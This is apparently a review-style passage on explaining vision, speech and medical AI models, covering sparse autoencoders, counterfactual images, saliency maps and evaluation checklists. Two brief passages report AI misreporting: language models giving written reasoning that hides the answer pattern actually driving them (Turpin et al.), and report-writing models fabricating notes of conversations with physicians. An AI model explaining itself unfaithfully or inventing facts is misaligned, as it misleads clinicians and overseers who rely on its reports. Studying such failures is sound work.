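A counterfactual explanation shows what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, describe earlier methods that look for the smallest change to an input that alters the prediction. With a neural network, though, the smallest change is often an invisible pattern of noise. Researchers therefore train a generative model to produce realistic images that the classifier scores differently, and then compare the images in each pair.

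DeGrave, Janizek, Lee and colleagues used this method to audit five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless skin lesions (*Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers*, 2023). The generative model altered each photograph to make it look more or less malignant to a classifier, and dermatologists described what had changed. The classifiers relied partly on the lesion's pigmentation, which dermatologists also use, and partly on the texture of the surrounding skin and the photograph's colour balance. A heat map could hardly have shown the effect of colour balance, because colour balance affects every pixel.

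The altered images show physicians what to look for, but several properties may change together, as they did in the COVID-19 radiographs, so someone still has to test each one separately. The method also can't reveal a property that the generative model hasn't learned to produce.

### Splitting internal activity into features

A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things. According to *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), the usual explanation is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It converts the activations x of one layer into a much longer list z, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds x from z:

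z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

A sparse autoencoder encodes a model's activations x as a vector z, then reconstructs them as x̂. Training minimises the error ||x - x̂||² plus a penalty that keeps few entries of z active. Each entry is a feature, which researchers name by inspecting the inputs that activate it most, though the name is a guess until someone tests it. Unlike TCAV, this method requires no list of concepts beforehand.

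Stevens and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on CLIP, a widely used image model. When they selected a blue jay's wing, the strongest feature also responded to blue feathers in other pictures. They lowered that feature, rebuilt the activations, added back what the autoencoder had failed to reproduce, and ran the rest of the model. The prediction changed from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. So the wing's colour mattered, which a heat map of the wing could not have shown. In another model, suppressing a "sand" feature changed a beach's label to earth and water without changing the labels in the rest of the scene. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often such an edit has the expected effect.

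Larger tests have given mixed results. Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (*AudioSAE*, 2026) trained sparse autoencoders with 6,144 features on two speech models, Whisper and HuBERT. Whisper sometimes detects speech in recordings that contain none, so they found the 100 features that best predicted this error and shifted their values in the direction associated with fewer errors. The table gives the share of recordings in which Whisper still detected speech, for three collections of recordings without speech. It also gives the word error rate on real speech.

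| Test | No steering | Moderate steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musan, false detections | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| FSD50K, false detections | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| WHAM, false detections | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| LibriSpeech, word error rate | 5.2% | 5.5% | 98.4% |

The features clearly affect Whisper's output. Strong steering nearly eliminates false detections but also leaves Whisper unable to transcribe speech, so the features affect more than false detections.

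Some of the team's other claims are weaker. They report that over 50% of the features remain consistent when the autoencoder starts from a different random seed, but for HuBERT they counted 7% in the first layer, 29% in the fourth, 48% in the seventh, 70% in the tenth and 51% in the twelfth. They also identified the right phoneme in about 90% of frames, but a frame counted as correct if any one of its active features carried the right label, and about 50 features are active at a time. They had to remove 1,152 features to make the spoken letter "A" unrecognisable, so no small group of features stands for "A". Recognition of the other vowels held up until they had removed more than 27% of all features, so the sounds are partly separate.

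Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, studied MAIRA-2, a model that writes reports on chest radiographs. A language model described 99.5% of the autoencoder's 16,384 features from the text that accompanied their strongest activations, then used each description to predict whether that feature would be active on new examples. Only 288 features (1.8%) had an F1 score above 0.75, and 46% scored below 0.5. A score of 0.75 is a modest standard, because a description so vague that the language model always predicts "active" would score 0.67 when half the examples are active. The low scores may also reflect how the features were labelled, because the language model saw no images.

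Bouzid and colleagues then amplified some of the well-described features and used another language model to judge how the reports changed. The features affected what MAIRA-2 wrote, but often not in the way their names suggest. In about 35% of cases, nothing changed. For any feature, at most 11.3% of reports changed only on the intended topic, and most features altered unrelated content more than the target. Amplifying a feature described as "immediate notification of findings by telephone" added a collapsed lung and fluid to one report.

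Other medical studies mostly test whether features are informative or easy to name. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), ten features were enough to keep 87.8% of an image model's performance on later tasks. The features therefore hold useful information, but this doesn't show that an existing classifier uses it. *MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) found features of a chest radiograph model more interpretable than its raw activations. Another AI model supplied the features' names. In pathology, Bouzid and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Le and colleagues that checked several tissue features by inspection. Automatic naming can also be circular. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that the same model named its features and scored the names, so a consistent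 mistake would raise the scores.

### Explanations in words

A vision-language model takes in images and text and writes text, so it can state a reason, such as "this is a melanoma because its border is irregular". The sentence names a property, which a heat map can't do, and patients can read it. But the model produces the sentence like any other text, by predicting likely words, and nothing in that process ensures that the stated reason matches the calculation behind the diagnosis. Bouzid and colleagues mention that report-writing models may fabricate notes about conversations with physicians, which no radiograph could support.

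Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) tested whether vision-language models use the same inputs for their answers and their explanations. In all the models, the text of the question contributed more than the image. The image contributed significantly more to the explanation than to the answer, so an explanation can describe visual evidence that played little part in the decision. Tests on text alone show the same problem more directly. Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave language models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then favoured (A) on new questions, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern.

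A written reason is at least a definite claim that someone can test. If the reason given for a diagnosis is an irregular border, a researcher can smooth the border in the image and check whether the diagnosis changes.

### Should interpretable models replace explanations?

Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. A post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful, because it would then be identical to the model and could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are. As an example of a poor explanation, she shows two heat maps of one photograph that look almost the same, although one is for "Siberian husky" and the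 other for "transverse flute". She also rejects the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful variables.

The first part of the argument applies best to methods that fit a simple model to a complex one, such as LIME. It is a weaker objection to masking tests, which measure only the effect of one change and can do so exactly.

The evidence on whether interpretable models are less accurate varies with the type of data. Additive models are often as accurate as more complex ones on tabular data. For images, Chen and colleagues report that ProtoPNet is about as accurate as a comparable ordinary network, but it matches some of the best networks only when several ProtoPNets are combined, which gives the reader several sets of prototypes to check. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* itself notes that prototype networks are harder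 to train. Kim and colleagues object that switching is burdensome for people who already have an accurate model. Rajkomar and colleagues' regression was less accurate than their neural networks, but it used far less of each patient's record, so the gap isn't a fair measure of the accuracy lost by choosing an interpretable model.

People may also misread interpretable models. A leaking concept model displays sensible concepts while relying on other information. Even an accurate display may not help people catch mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a simple model. Those who could see its few factors and their weights were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it made a large error, perhaps because they had more information to take in.

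Direct comparisons between kinds of explanation are rare. In the radiography trial by Prinster and colleagues, doctors did better with explanations based on image features than with prototypes. *HIVE* (2022), with nearly 1,000 participants, compared Grad-CAM and three models that are interpretable by design, two of them based on prototypes. With all four, participants tended to trust the explanations even when the prediction was wrong, and struggled to tell right predictions from wrong ones. They also often disagreed with the prototype models about which image parts were similar.

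## Why do vision, speech and medicine study explanations differently?

Researchers in computer vision, speech and medicine use many of the same attribution methods, but their data, readers and risks differ. The fields overlap because medical data can include images, such as radiographs, and recordings of patients' voices. The table gives the typical case for each field.

| | Photographs | Speech | Medicine |
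|---|---|---|---|
| What a unit of input means | A pixel means little, but people recognise most patches | A waveform value means nothing, but a word does | A laboratory value has a meaning of its own, but a pixel in a scan doesn't |
| Who can say what the right evidence is | Almost anyone | Anyone for a word, few people for a symptom | Specialists, who often disagree |
| Who reads the explanation | Mostly researchers and developers | Mostly researchers and developers | Researchers, and in principle clinicians, patients and regulators |
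| What data researchers can share | Large public collections | Large collections of ordinary speech, small ones of patients' speech | Some public collections, many private ones |
| What an error costs | Often only a worse benchmark score | Often a wrong word, but more in medical dictation or an emergency call | A missed disease or needless treatment |

Systematic reviews support parts of the medical column and the clinical part of the speech column. The photograph column and the row on errors are based only on impressions.

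### How the differences shape the research

A single value in a sound recording means nothing on its own, so speech researchers often choose a model's inputs partly to make the explanation readable. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* (2026), a review of 30 studies, describes how choosing readable inputs can make predictions less accurate. Clinicians can easily relate a score for jitter, the small variation between one vibration of the vocal folds and the next, to a diagnosis. Spectrograms are harder to read, and cepstral coefficients, a compressed summary of the spectrum, are harder still. The internal frames of models like wav2vec 2.0 are the hardest to read but tend to give the best predictions.

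In *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026) found a similar division among 371 studies. Deep learning was the main approach in 260. Another 67 used older kinds of machine learning, often on measurements computed from the scan, which have names a doctor can read.

The supply of annotations matters as much as the units. In speech recognition, software can produce them. Ranjan and colleagues, for example, automatically aligned the transcript with the recording to find when each word was spoken. Marking a symptom in a voice takes several trained experts, so such annotations are scarce. Ten of the 30 clinical voice studies instead compared their explanations with the medical literature, which, according to the review, invites confirmation bias.

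*A systematic review of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2025), which covers the detection of cognitive decline from speech, reports that models consistently identified pause patterns and speech rate as markers. Hesitation is a sensible sign of dementia, but pauses also expose background noise, the shortcut in the Pitt corpus. A model whose explanation highlights pauses could be using either one, even though the explanation agrees with the literature.

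Clinical speech research also rarely reaches the people it is for. According to *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, all 30 studies produced explanations suited to AI researchers, and about half had only authors from technical fields. Having a clinician as an author didn't lead to a formal evaluation by clinicians.

The nature of sound can't be the whole reason, because researchers outside medicine have tested audio explanations on people. *AudioMNIST* (Becker et al., 2018), a paper on spoken digits, reports a user study in which people interpreted audible explanations better than visual ones. *Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process* (2021) reports think-aloud sessions and a controlled experiment that tested explanations for a model that recognises emotion in a voice.

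Limited data restricts how much researchers can learn about a disease from an explanation. The collections of recordings in the clinical voice review ranged from about 15 participants to several hundred, and several groups used the same ones. Both dementia studies used a collection called ADReSS, so if their explanations agree, the cause may be the disease or something peculiar to those recordings. The reviewers judged that 23 of the 25 studies they could assess had a high risk of bias in their model evaluations, mainly because the test sets were small. If a model is overfitted, even a perfectly faithful explanation of it describes patterns in its training data that may have little to do with the illness.

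### What the reviews have counted

Pertuz, Ortega and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency of breast lesions in breast cancer detection using artificial intelligence*, cite a survey in which 37% of diagnostic-test studies in radiology used some form of explanation. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* gives a lower figure, 18.8%. The two figures cover different kinds of study, so they don't show a trend. Many brain tumour models outline the tumour, and researchers may see less need for a heat map when the output already shows a location.

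Other reviews show what researchers did to check explanations, but they can't show how common explanations are because they include only studies that offer one. The next table compares the reviews of cancer imaging and clinical voice with a third, *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026).

| | Cancer imaging | Dental imaging | Clinical voice and speech |
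|---|---|---|---|
| Studies | 371, from 2017 to 2024 | 61, from 2022 to 2026 | 30, all but one from 2020 or later |
| Most common explanations | Heat maps and other visualisations (163 studies) | Grad-CAM (36 studies) | Ablation studies and plots of internal activity (9 studies each) |
| Tests of faithfulness | Not counted separately | None | None by masking |
| Evaluation by people | Experts or users in at least 104 studies | Clinicians reviewed explanations in 28 studies; 16 had reader studies | None |

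In cancer imaging, 178 studies (48%) reported no check of their explanations. Ten used quantitative metrics and 74 used a mixture of methods. Even if all 84 had measured faithfulness, they would be only 23% of the total. The true share is probably much smaller, because a quantitative metric may only measure an explanation's overlap with a tumour.

In 56 of the 61 dental studies, the researchers did check whether the map marked an anatomically sensible place, usually by eye, and only six used a formal localisation score. The zero for faithfulness depends on a strict definition, since Al-Hammad and colleagues did not count two studies that evaluated their explanations by ablation. Reader studies, in which people assess cases or a model's output, were more common than one might expect, but only one study measured clinicians' trust.

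Of the clinical voice studies, six checked their explanations on other data, one compared them with annotations, ten relied on the literature, and twelve reported explanations without any check. These add up to 29, so the review seems to have left one study out. A pattern that recurs in a second dataset is more stable than one that doesn't, but both models could rely on the same shortcut.

Some of the difference in methods comes from what reviewers count as an explanation. An ablation study removes a type of input or a part of the model and measures how performance changes. A t-SNE plot places recordings close together if the model represents them similarly. Neither scores the parts of one patient's recording, so a review of heat maps would probably leave both out.

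Judging by the figures, researchers working on medical images have asked clinicians about their models' explanations fairly often, while those working on clinical speech apparently haven't done so formally. Both groups work in medicine, so the harm that errors can cause doesn't explain the difference, but images may be easier to show to a doctor.

There is less quantitative evidence outside medicine. *Audio Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a general review, says that most methods concentrate on visual and textual explanations, and *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) still describes audio explanations as largely waveform scores, spectrogram heat maps and lists of features. In *Explainability for Speech Models*, Fucci, Savoldi and colleagues (2024) judge that attribution for speech lags behind other uses. These are informed opinions without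 percentages. The claim that vision researchers test faithfulness more often than medical researchers is also only an impression. Vision researchers invented most of the tests, but that doesn't show how many use them routinely.

### How methods and tests travel

Attribution methods move between fields quickly because their calculations need little adjustment. *Open Challenges in Synthetic Speech Detection* (2022) reasons that methods for explaining image classifiers, such as Grad-CAM, can also explain detectors of fake speech, because many audio models build on computer vision. Five of the clinical voice studies used Grad-CAM. Researchers applied attention rollout to text transformers, then to image transformers, and later to a detector of voice disorders and to Whisper.

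When an explanation method moves from images to speech, most readers can no longer judge the result, because few people can look at a marked patch of a spectrogram and recognize a tremor on one syllable. The method's mathematical justification can also fail to carry over. For example, researchers have applied Grad-CAM, which was developed for convolutional networks, to transformers, where its link with the class score no longer holds.

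Tests of explanations have spread between fields more slowly than the explanation methods themselves. Deletion and insertion curves, which test faithfulness, date from 2018, yet the dental review found no faithfulness tests in studies published up to 2026. Poolpol and colleagues write that attention masking, the cleanest way to remove a patch from a transformer's calculation, is still uncommon in medical imaging.

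I suspect this delay has more to do with the audience than with the effort required. Medical readers and reviewers want to know whether a map marks the disease, and comparing the map with a specialist's outline shows this directly. Effort is a poor explanation because a deletion curve with steps of 5% takes 21 runs of the model per image and no expert, whereas an outline takes a specialist's time. Convenience also plays a part. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* reports that researchers often chose Grad-CAM because it is easy to visualise.

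*Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 124 medical imaging studies, nevertheless recommends testing faithfulness by masking the highlighted regions and computing deletion and insertion curves. Where doctors need rapid results, it suggests only 5 to 10 steps per deletion curve, which may be too coarse for small lesions. With ten steps, the first step removes 10% of the image. If a lesion fills 2% of the image, that step removes the whole lesion whether a map ranks it first or ranks healthy tissue covering up to 8% of the image ahead of it, so the two maps may get identical scores.

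### When an expert's outline replaces a test of the model

The mammography study by Pertuz and colleagues shows how many questions an annotation can leave unanswered. They ran four AI systems on mammograms from 191 Finnish women with breast cancer and 191 without, and made Grad-CAM maps. Two radiologists outlined the lesions. The team measured the overlap between the maps and the outlines with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, so 100% is a perfect match. For each map, they chose the threshold that gave the greatest overlap.

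| System | AUROC | Median Dice |
|---|---|---|
| End2End | 0.688 | 4.2% |
| DMV-CNN | 0.571 | 38.0% |
| GMIC | 0.571 | 29.1% |
| GLAM | 0.528 | 10.8% |

The most accurate system had the least overlap. Pertuz and colleagues conclude that it uses information from large regions of the breast, not only from lesions. They may be right, and other research has found that the texture of the whole breast helps to predict future cancer. But the study compares a map with an outline, and neither measures what changes the system's output.

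A map can cover the whole lesion and still have a low Dice coefficient. If a lesion fills 1% of an image and the map marks 40% of the image, including the whole lesion, the coefficient is 2 × 1 / (40 + 1), or 4.9%, close to the result for End2End. The map could be that broad because the system uses the whole breast, or because Grad-CAM produces broad maps for this network.

Masking the lesion, and then healthy tissue of the same size, could distinguish between these possibilities. More careful outlines wouldn't help, because they would only describe the disease more precisely. The four systems that the maps explain were also all weak detectors on the Finnish mammograms, with AUROCs about 0.26 to 0.36 lower than their developers had reported.

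Scoring maps against the outline also penalises maps that correctly show a model relying on a shortcut, such as the laterality markers in the COVID-19 radiographs. A team that chooses its attribution method by localisation may therefore discard the method that would have revealed the shortcut.

### Rules and checklists

Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, AI in digital medical products for diagnosing cancer is classed as high-risk. Fotopoulos and colleagues write that providers must manage risks throughout the system's life and meet requirements for transparency, human oversight and robustness. The system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National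 Law Review.

That description doesn't require a heat map or a faithfulness test. With clear instructions and reliable error rates, a hospital might interpret a risk score correctly, while an untested heat map could mislead it. Fotopoulos and colleagues worry that, without proper validation, explanations will become a "checkbox" feature that developers add to satisfy regulators but clinicians can't use.

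A review that Fotopoulos and colleagues cite counted more than 900 AI-enabled medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved for sale, 717 of them for radiology. Of the radiology devices, it found documented prospective testing, which follows new patients instead of reusing old records, for only 33, and tests that included a human user for 56. With so few tests of people using the devices, the approval process can provide little evidence about whether their explanations help.

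Journals and researchers also have reporting guidelines. TRIPOD+AI covers prediction models, CLAIM covers medical imaging, and DECIDE-AI covers early trials in clinics. Al-Hammad and colleagues say these guidelines support fuller reporting, though none is specific to explanations in their field. Brankovic and colleagues wrote the CLIX-M checklist because they found that existing guidelines don't fully address how to evaluate explanations.

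CLIX-M has 14 items. Clinicians rate explanations on four-point scales for relevance, coherence and actionability, and developers report properties including correctness, confidence and consistency. None of the items involves a masking test or a comparison with a network whose weights are random. Correctness here means agreement with a ground truth rather than faithfulness to the model, and the suggested measures for images are hit rate and intersection over union. A map that accurately shows a model relying on a laterality marker would therefore count as incorrect. Other items might still expose this reliance, since they cover checking for bias and comparing the main contributing features in right and wrong predictions.

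The checklist also advises developers to show end users only highly relevant and actionable variables, and to treat others, such as length of stay, as optional context. This keeps the screen readable, but it can hide the main reason for a prediction. Suppose a long stay raises a patient's predicted risk by 12 percentage points and a high oxygen flow raises it by 3. If the screen lists only the oxygen flow, a doctor may conclude that the patient's breathing set off the alarm.
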